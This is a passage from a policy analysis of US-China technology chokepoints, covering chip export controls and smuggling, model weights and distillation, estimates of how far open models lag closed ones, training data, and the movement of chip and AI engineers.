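Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. Camba cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The median was about 140,000, or 6 to 10 percent of China's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put the number in the tens of thousands. Nvidia legally sold China far more that year, about a million chips, but most were weaker models designed to comply with the export controls. Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 of its 910B chips in the same year.

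FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that a black market is evidence that the controls hurt the country they target. Smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches without warranties, so it is hard to build a large training system from them. This is a reasonable argument that the controls provide leverage, although each smuggled chip is still one they failed to block.

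Gray-market prices give a rough measure of that leverage. Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers typically pay several times the outside price for HBM on the gray market. If a stack costs $300 abroad and a Chinese buyer pays $900, legal access would be worth at least $600 per stack to that buyer. The worldwide memory shortage has raised HBM prices for everyone, so comparing the two prices helps separate the effect of the controls from that of the shortage. If the gap shrank while enforcement stayed equally strict, that would be a good sign that Chinese substitutes were improving.

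Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, a workaround that Dallas described in 2024. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to rented chips abroad, the Business Times reported that month in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

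That would be a large setback in an industry where models become outdated within months. It also suggests that Moonshot cannot simply switch to domestic chips. But the report relies on unnamed sources and describes an expectation, and the rule may leave Moonshot with some access. Moonshot's actual release dates over the next two years will be much better evidence.

### Should the United States sell older chips?

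Nvidia's H200, the older chip that Washington cleared for some Chinese customers in late 2025, does arithmetic as fast as the H100. A million H200s would therefore give China more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026, but only about 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's production.

Camba defends selling older Nvidia chips to China as a way to keep it dependent. The chips are still better than Chinese ones, so Chinese companies keep using CUDA and have less reason to build a complete alternative. The revenue also helps Nvidia develop its next generation. FDD replies that China's government will not allow lasting dependence. It was funding a domestic chip industry years before the American controls, and state media warned companies against relying on American chips even after Washington approved sales of a weaker Nvidia model in August 2025. In FDD's view, China would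 use the imported chips to close the gap while continuing to replace them.

The claim that H200 sales would take customers from Huawei is weak for now. Huawei was able to raise its prices sharply in 2026, and a shortage of memory, rather than of customers, limits how many chips it can make. Imported H200s might reduce its profits, but they would mostly add to China's computing power. Even if H200 sales stopped Huawei from making any chips, a million H200s a year would give China about as much new computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce with Chinese HBM in 2028.

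The argument about revenue is not much stronger. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is so scarce that Nvidia is considering putting less of it in its next flagship chip, so the memory in an H200 sold to China could probably have gone into a chip for another customer. CSIS found that leading chip companies increased their research spending after losing Chinese sales, although that was during a boom.

The strongest reason to sell Nvidia's H200s to China is that sales could slow the improvement of CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips. China's best AI companies push their hardware to its limits and find faults that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this could make CANN competitive over time, and that export controls help Huawei by moving more work onto Ascend. If those companies can buy H200s, Huawei loses some of its most useful testers. The effect could be large, because Chinese AI companies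 still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

A government that wants to limit China's computing power in the next few years should therefore be reluctant to sell it chips, while one that wants to bargain has more reason to sell them. But China could weaken any later threat to stop sales by stockpiling chips while developing Huawei's CANN software.

Because Washington licensed H200 sales to only some Chinese customers, researchers could compare those companies with similar ones that did not get the chips. If the licensed companies did less of their training on Ascend and contributed less to its software, that would support the argument that sales create dependence. If they kept moving to Ascend at the same rate, the sales would have created little dependence. Ascend prices and orders after large H200 deliveries would show whether imports replace Chinese chips or add to them.

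Market share in China is a poor test of whether Huawei has caught up with Nvidia. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But Huawei can win that market without making a chip as good as Nvidia's, because export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out and Beijing discourages companies from buying the others.

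### Are chips a permanent chokepoint?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington relies too heavily on hardware. Smugglers get some chips past the controls, and AI developers can get more from each chip by improving their algorithms and model designs. Countries also benefit from AI by using it widely, which often requires only small models. The article cites DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a low price despite limited computing power. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented."

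Supporters reply that the controls are meant to slow China down and raise its costs, so they can succeed without being permanent or airtight. FDD adds that Chinese technology founders have named the controls, rather than a lack of money or engineers, as the main obstacle to growth. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

Better algorithms can leave the American lead intact. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, American companies can use it too, and they still have far more chips. But the method also helps China reach any fixed level of ability sooner. Chip controls, like the supercomputer controls of the 1990s, may therefore preserve an advantage in the most demanding AI work long after they have stopped preventing China from doing things that matter militarily.

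Chatham House wants governments to add other controls, including checks on who can rent advanced computing through the cloud. The November rule is a step in that direction and closes an important gap, but it also gives Chinese companies that had been renting Nvidia chips a new reason to make Ascend work.

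## Model weights and training data

Chinese companies want AI chips mainly to train and run models. A trained model could also be a chokepoint, but it is much easier to copy than a chip or a jet engine. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Training a leading model is very expensive. Developers pay this cost before they know what the model will be worth (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). But the finished weights are only a file. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive and take less than 40 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection.

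High capital intensity protects a chip plant because a rival has to build its own, but it does not protect a finished model from a rival that can get its weights. The seven candidate factors therefore apply very differently to copying a model and to training its successor.

| Factor | Copying a finished model | Training the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Capital intensity | Almost none | Very high |
| Learning curve | Almost none | Moderate |
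| Few, united suppliers | One publisher can end denial | The US and its allies control the best chips |
| System integration | Low | High, since thousands of chips must work together |
| Complements | Chips to run it | Chips, data and experienced researchers |
| Rival's resources | Matter little | Matter a lot |
| Speed of frontier | The copy is outdated within months | The developer must keep spending to stay level |

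### Publication, theft and distillation

A model spreads most simply when its developer publishes it as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. The UK's AI Security Institute stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publication is irreversible. Users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor what people do with it, so the model can no longer be kept from rivals once it is released.

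A user who downloads a model's weights does not get the training data, the training software or the lessons of failed experiments. The user can adapt the model with some extra training, but building a better one from scratch still takes many chips. Marciniak argues that open weights lower some barriers to entry but leave newcomers dependent on advanced chips, cloud companies and capital. Similarly, the Soviet Union imported whole chemical plants but did not learn to build them.

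There are also too many developers for a government to stop all of them from publishing weights. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, also publish weights. Even if a government persuaded most developers to keep their models closed, a single good open model would be enough to supply everyone.

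A rival that steals a private model gets the same kind of file. This is much more useful than the aircraft designs that hackers took from the Pentagon, because the thief does not have to manufacture anything. With enough chips and suitable software, the stolen model works as well as the original. But the thief gets only one version, so a country whose own models are four months behind saves about four months by stealing the best model on the market. Stealing an unreleased model could save more. The thief could also use either model to produce training data for its own models.

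In distillation, the rival never obtains the file. It puts questions to a powerful "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024:

1. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model.
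2. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, which helped them assemble 10,750 training examples in two languages.
3. They used the examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba further.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that a developer pays for an expensive query once and can train on the answer many times.

Distillation can transfer selected skills, but not everything the teacher model can do, and the student's developer still needs computing power. The rival also doesn't learn how to build a better teacher. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

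### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on December 3, 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

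Epoch AI calculated that the best open models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. That standard is lenient, and requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average lag to six months.

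The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and uses the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty (CAISI 2026). On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI put the Chinese model about eight months behind. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), another Chinese model matched an American one that was six months older.

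The table also includes two studies of cyber skills, one by AISI and one listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Study | Open model | Skills tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter standard |
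| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

All the named models except Amazon's are Chinese, so the table is also a fair guide to how far China trails the United States. The US lead of three to eight months is much shorter than the lead in lithography.

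The lag is not clearly shrinking. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in early 2026. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, but it warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models on preliminary cyber tests.

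### Why the lag may be larger than it looks

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, compared with CAISI's eight. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. These are four of CAISI's results.

| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, competition mathematics | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | Yes | 96% | 90% |
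| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, software engineering | No | 78% | 44% |

Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI thinks that open-model developers do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, likewise found that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. But whether a test is private only partly explains the gap it shows. Both models get almost everything right on the mathematics test, so it could not reveal a gap even if nobody had tuned for it. A public test can also show a large gap. On a public set of difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent, while CAISI estimated 32 percent for DeepSeek's model.

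Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so open models are further behind what those developers have built than what they have released. The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, although neither it nor the Claude model it matched had changed.

A lag measured in months can also understate a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that advance.

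AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best performance out of them. Even so, the lower figures in the table probably understate how far open models lag, and six to eight months is a better estimate for difficult work that developers could not prepare for.

A user who has the weights may still be unable to afford the hardware to run them. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Smaller models are easier to run, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

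### How much of the catch-up is distillation?

*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September 2026. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused the same company of distilling from Anthropic. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and neither estimated how many months distillation had taken off the gap.

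The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the accusation that its developer trained it on answers collected from American models. A model trained this way should be strongest on the topics those answers cover, and they would include fewer cyber answers because American companies' safeguards block some cyber requests. But tuning a model to popular tests would produce the same pattern.

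The best evidence that distillation matters comes from attempts to stop it. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One anonymous source attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, which suggests that distillation is more than a minor convenience. But this is one person's account of one model, and ordinary problems may also have contributed to the delay.

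Z.ai's other release that month supports the opposite view. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, but the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, Z.ai's engineers contributed something they could not have got by copying answers.

In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored less than 2 points below OpenAI's GPT-5 with about an eleventh as much training computation. Distillation could explain that saving, but so could methods that the whole industry learned in the almost six months between GPT-5's release and Kimi K2.5's. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 86 times as much computation. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but an 86-fold difference suggests that developers' skill matters a lot.

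If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was better safeguards against distillation or the American rule on renting chips abroad, because the rule took effect just as the safeguards were improving. A long period of effective safeguards would otherwise show how much Chinese developers depended on distillation.

### What a free model does to prices

An open model limits what the seller of a closed one can charge. Suppose a closed model does a job worth $20 to a customer. The best open model does it less well, so its work is worth $14, and it costs $6 to run. The customer would net $8 with the open model, and so will pay at most $12 for the closed one.

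| | Value of closed model's work | Value of open model's work | Cost of running open model | Highest price for closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model is ahead | $20 | $14 | $6 | $12 |
| Open model catches up | $20 | $20 | $6 | $6 |
| Seller releases a better model | $26 | $20 | $6 | $12 |

If the closed model also costs $6 to run, its seller earns $6 per job, then nothing, then $6 again. The seller can charge only for its lead over the best free open model, and it has to pay for new training each time an open model catches up. Each lead lasts roughly three to eight months.

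In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models always solved. A customer with only such tasks has little reason to pay the extra $9. However, open models are not always cheaper. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and the Chinese model ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the test.

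Customers still pay a great deal for the lead that closed models hold. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, although they judged that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had produced it. Presumably some buyers need the hardest tasks done and others find switching troublesome. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper open models.

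Open models also limit a government's leverage. If the United States cut a country off from closed American models, the country would lose only the advantage those models have over open ones. China gains little leverage from publishing its models, because it cannot take them back. It could stop publishing new ones, but foreign users would keep the old ones and have time to find another supplier.

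### Which data can a supplier withhold?

Developers need more and more data to train models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that training data per active parameter (one the model uses for each word it processes) had grown 3.1-fold a year in open models since 2022. A well-known 2022 formula recommends about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, but recent models used 20 times as many, or about 400. At that rate, a model with 50 billion active parameters would train on about 20 trillion tokens.

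Marciniak cites a United Nations report that counts data, infrastructure and skills among the points of strategic leverage in AI. Whether data provides such leverage depends heavily on the kind of data.

| Kind of data | Can its owner withhold it? | How a rival can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Hardly | Collect the same pages |
| Licensed archives | Yes, unless copies leak | Use other archives, which may be worse |
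| Expert feedback | Yes | Hire other experts, or distill |
| Records of product use | Yes | Attract its own users |
| Synthetic data | Only if it comes from a closed model | Generate it with an open model |

Public text is the largest source of training data but the weakest chokepoint, because a website that blocks data collectors cannot erase the copies they already have. Licensed archives, such as a publisher's back catalog or a hospital's records, are easier to protect because the owner can choose its customers. These archives matter most in narrow fields where few substitutes exist. A rival building a general model can usually find other books and articles that cover the same material.

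Experts improve models by writing good answers, grading the model's attempts and setting difficult problems. An American company can keep this material secret, but China has plenty of engineers and scientists who can produce similar material. The documents that Reuters reviewed describe specialists in China preparing training material for smaller models. Distillation also passes on some of the American experts' work, since a teacher model's answers reflect their corrections.

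Records of product use are probably the hardest training data to replace. When a programmer rejects a model's suggested change and writes a better one, the company running the service can learn from a real failure. The company with the most customers collects the most records, which may help it attract more customers. A rival cannot download these records or easily invent them. Chinese companies have many users at home, but those that publish their weights lose some of this information, because people who run a model on their own machines send no data back to its developer. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these records improve a model, because companies keep them private.

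Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. Alibaba's researchers used OpenAI models to create training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller models. Chatham House credits synthetic data with part of DeepSeek's success with limited chips. In mathematics and programming, a developer can generate many attempts at a problem, check them automatically and keep the correct ones. This requires a lot of computing power, but no American model or human author. Synthetic data can therefore make up for some of the data a country lacks, though this is harder if the country is short of chips.

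### A paper wall, or an advantage in computing?

Goswami expects attempts to keep AI from a rival to fail even more thoroughly than controls on chips, because AI depends heavily on algorithms, software and methods, which no coalition can keep within its borders. Goswami thinks these attempts mostly speed up the separation of the American and Chinese industries.

The measured lag strongly supports Goswami's view when applied to any particular level of ability. An open model will probably be able to do within a year what the best closed model can do today. That is soon enough to matter for security. GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by six or seven months in cyber skills, yet Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Chatham House wants governments to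 control who can query advanced models, and at what scale. Such controls could work for closed models, but they cannot stop people from running an open model on their own chips.

Goswami is less convincing about the resources behind China's progress. The argument relies partly on China's "massive compute resources," but Chinese companies together make only about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. They have partly made up the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad and distilling American models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American developers clamping down on both at once. China's small lag in 2026 is therefore evidence about restrictions with gaps, and tighter restrictions might work better.

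Moonshot expects that losing its rented chips would at least double the usual six months between its major releases, which could leave it much further behind the leaders. Suppose the leaders improve steadily and each new Moonshot model is three months behind them at release. With a release every six months, Moonshot is six months behind on average and nine just before its next release. With a release every year, those figures rise to nine and fifteen. China as a whole would fall behind by less if its developers released models at different times, but a shortage of computing would slow most of them at once. New models might also be further behind at release.

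A country with more chips keeps an advantage even when a model's weights are published, because computing power matters for running models as well as training them. If two countries have the same weights, the one with 20 times as many chips can run 20 times as many copies and use more of them for research, software and synthetic data for the next model.

Model weights are therefore a poor chokepoint for a government that wants to deny a rival a fixed ability, such as finding ways to attack a browser. Controlling computing power gives it a better chance of staying ahead in the newest models and in the amount of work they do. How much better is uncertain, because American companies' large advantage in chips has so far produced a lead of only months. If Chinese models are still three to eight months behind at the end of 2027, after a year of tighter limits on both rented chips and distillation,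 Goswami's view will look much stronger. A lag of well over a year would suggest that Chinese developers had relied heavily on American chips and models to keep up.

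## Researchers and engineers as carriers of know-how

Much of what a rival lacks is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and take with them when they change jobs. Experienced engineers are a chokepoint because there are few of them and they take decades to train. Hiring them is also the most common way around a chokepoint. In CSET's 2021 survey, seven experts rated skilled people as the most important thing China lacked in chipmaking tools. According to the AI Futures Project, these ratings made skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints, and chipmaking machines that China could examine, combined.

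A government can stop a machine at the border, but it has much less power over where people work. Courts enforce employment contracts only for a limited time, and export rules mostly bind a country's own citizens and residents.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung

*The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) reconstructs the best-documented case from confidential court judgments. Liang worked at TSMC for 17 years and invented part of its technology for FinFETs, the three-dimensional transistors used in later chips. TSMC passed him over for promotion in 2006, and he left in 2009. He would forfeit half his stock bonuses if he joined a competitor within two years.

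Liang became a visiting professor at a South Korean university affiliated with Samsung. TSMC's lawyers later found that he was teaching inside a Samsung factory complex and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. In July 2011, two months after TSMC paid him for the last of his withheld shares, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's processor division. Five former TSMC colleagues went with him.

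TSMC sued, and its experts compared four generations of chips under electron microscopes. Samsung's technology originally came from IBM, and they found that its 65 nm chips resembled IBM's. The next three generations increasingly resembled TSMC's, and seven key parts of Samsung's process were nearly identical to TSMC's. In December 2014 Samsung began mass-producing 14 nm chips, at least six months before TSMC expected to start producing its equivalent.

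In May 2014, a Taiwanese court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) notes that this was the first time a Taiwanese court had barred a former executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete agreement had expired. But Liang had already been at Samsung for almost three years when the ban was imposed, and Samsung's 14 nm chips were on the market before the Supreme Court upheld it.

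TSMC paid for the comparison, and similar chips do not prove that anyone passed on secrets. Samsung could have learned some of the same things by cutting open TSMC's chips. TSMC also argued that Liang could save Samsung time and money without revealing any secret, by advising it which direction to take. Courts cannot easily stop an engineer from giving such advice. Liang reportedly persuaded Samsung to skip 20 nm and go straight to 14 nm.

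### The same engineer with and without the tools

In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC. Three years later he threatened to resign because the board had recruited his former boss without consulting him. In his letter to the board, quoted in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he wrote that he had completed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, and that an average company would need more than ten. He had good reason to stress his own importance, but investors seem to have agreed that he was important, since SMIC's shares fell almost 10 percent on the news, according to Bloomberg's *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020).

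Liang stayed, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Alum Ryang Myeong-sung Breaks Through US Semiconductor Regulations* gives him much of the credit.

Liang's progress was far slower after 2020. SETN's *梁孟松低調神隱4年？* (2026) reports that he is still co-chief executive and received new shares in April 2026. By that June, SMIC had still not reached a commercially viable yield at 5 nm. TSMC had gone from 7 nm to 5 nm in two years, using EUV machines that SMIC could not buy. Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020) reported that even Liang's 7 nm work mostly required imported equipment and materials. SMIC would probably have slowed down anyway, because each generation is harder than the last. But Liang was in charge throughout, so the lack of tools is the most likely reason for most of the delay.

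SMIC's earlier hires from TSMC also had mixed results. SMIC's founder staffed the company with TSMC engineers in 2000, according to Verdict, and within a few years TSMC found that SMIC's chips were nearly identical to its own. TSMC sued and won. But when Liang arrived in 2017, SMIC was still working on 28 nm chips while TSMC was making 10 nm ones.

Chiang Shang-yi, the former boss whose appointment angered Liang, had run research at TSMC. In 2019 he left SMIC to help set up Hongxin, a multibillion-dollar chip startup in Wuhan, and resigned within a year as it ran out of cash. He later called joining SMIC the stupidest thing he had ever done, and said his superiors did not trust him because of his American and Taiwanese citizenships, according to DigiTimes.

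| Employer | People hired | What else it had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, from 2000 | A team from TSMC | Most foreign tools | Quick start, then fell behind |
| Samsung, from 2011 | Liang and five colleagues | All foreign tools, a large budget, advanced factories | Passed TSMC by 2014 |
| Hongxin, 2019–2020 | Chiang | Too little cash | No production |
| SMIC, 2017–2020 | Liang | Foreign tools except EUV | From 28 nm to 7 nm |
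| SMIC, 2021 to mid-2026 | Liang | Fewer new foreign tools, no EUV | No viable 5 nm yield |

An expert seems to help most when the new employer already has everything else it needs. Samsung could act on Liang's advice immediately, while Hongxin had nothing for Chiang to improve.

### ASML's former engineers

China's EUV project is a harder test, because the recruits have to help build the tool itself. In 2019 China began aggressively recruiting chip experts working abroad. Reuters found signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus subsidies for buying a home. The Shenzhen project's recruits include recently retired engineers born in China, who know a lot about ASML's machines and have fewer professional ties restraining them. They work under false names, and one veteran recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases.

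Recruiting researchers and engineers costs little compared with buying the equipment. A hundred signing bonuses of $700,000 would cost $70 million, less than a third of the price of one EUV machine.

ASML has few ways to stop former employees from taking their know-how to rivals. European privacy laws limit how far it can track them, and confidentiality agreements are difficult to enforce abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the engineer filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support. ASML also restricts knowledge of EUV to selected employees, which limits what any one of them can take away.

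Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The prototype has progressed unevenly, which fits the recruits' backgrounds. It can generate EUV light, and one of the most prominent people to return to China is Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. Lin's team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The project's biggest weakness is its optics, which ASML's veterans probably know less about making because Zeiss makes them.

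Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that developing the optics for ASML's newest machine took more than 10 million working hours, or about 5,900 years of work at 1,700 hours a year. An engineer with thirty years of experience would account for half a percent of that. A newcomer could skip some of those hours, because many went into ideas that failed, and a veteran can warn against those. But no one person knows all the failures, so China would need to hire people from many specialties and several companies.

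### The American rule on people

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted what its own people could do for Chinese chipmakers. The rule covers "US persons," meaning American companies, citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. They need a license to deliver or service items for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, or to authorize such work, even if the items are entirely foreign. The thresholds were:

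- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with FinFETs or other three-dimensional transistors;
- DRAM chips at 18 nm and below;
- NAND flash, which stores data in phones, with 128 or more layers.

Within days of the rule, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers pulled engineers out of the memory maker YMTC. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 Americans among the senior executives of 16 publicly traded Chinese chip companies. The rule would also have affected Chiang, an American citizen, but he had left SMIC the year before.

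Some of these executives could escape the rule by giving up US citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese etching company AMEC, was an American citizen in 2022, but the company listed him as Chinese by 2025. Beijing can make this easier by issuing Chinese passports. Two people familiar with Chinese recruitment told Reuters that some naturalized citizens of other countries had received them and kept their foreign passports, although China officially bans dual citizenship. An American who kept US citizenship would still be subject to the rule.

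The rule also does not cover most of the world's engineers. It did not force Liang to leave SMIC. Huawei has hired optics and simulation experts for its research institutes in Germany, so it can learn from some Europeans without asking them to move to China. In 2023 Washington also exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or many allied countries, leaving other rules and the companies' own governments to control what those companies sell.

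It's hard to measure how much the rule slowed Chinese chipmakers, because Washington restricted advanced tools and chips on the same day. The rule probably did the most damage at first, when factories suddenly lost the people who maintained their machines. Chinese engineers can learn to service an etching tool in a few years, so the damage from losing those people should fade.

### Where AI researchers study and work

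An AI researcher needs fewer specialized tools than a lithography engineer, and much of the knowledge in AI is in published papers. AI researchers should therefore be able to move between countries and become productive quickly if they have enough chips.

MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, tracked the movements of AI researchers in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024). It sampled researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and recorded where they had earned their first degrees and where they worked or studied.

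| Share of leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Based in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Based in China | 11% | 28% |
| Chinese graduates' share of those based in the United States | 27% | 38% |

These figures imply that China gained mainly because far more of its graduates joined the field and stayed home, not because large numbers of Chinese researchers returned from America. Chinese graduates based in the United States made up about 16 percent of all the leading researchers in both years (27 percent of 59 percent, then 38 percent of 42 percent). The conference accepted almost twice as many papers in 2022, so the number of these graduates grew. But the share of Chinese graduates based in the United States fell from about 55 percent to 34 percent.

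The United States kept a larger lead among the top 2 percent of researchers. About 57 percent of them were based there in 2022, and 12 percent in China. The conference data may exaggerate the American decline because it excludes companies that keep their research secret.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), a follow-up by the Carnegie Endowment, looked at 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions. An average of about 2 percent left each year, during a period that included the pandemic, the chip controls and growing suspicion of Chinese scientists. However, these researchers were already established, and students who have not yet settled may be much easier to discourage.

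DeepSeek shows how much a company can do with researchers who never left China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of 201 researchers who wrote the company's papers. More than half (111) had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter (49) had been at an American institution at some point. The study relied on publication records, which can miss a degree or job that produced no papers, so more of the researchers may have had American experience. Even so, restricting Chinese students in the United States would not have stopped DeepSeek from assembling most of this team.

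Recent American policy has made it harder for foreign researchers to come to the United States. In September 2025 the government introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, when the applicant is outside the country. The White House also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, although Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026. A survey by the Institute of International Education found that new enrollment of foreign students at American universities fell 17 percent in the fall of 2025. The survey covers every subject and country, so we can't tell from it how many future AI researchers went elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment's count came too early to show the effect of these policies, and it would miss students who never arrived. A student who started a doctorate in China instead of the United States in 2025 may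 not become a leading researcher until the 2030s.

### Do people lead or follow?

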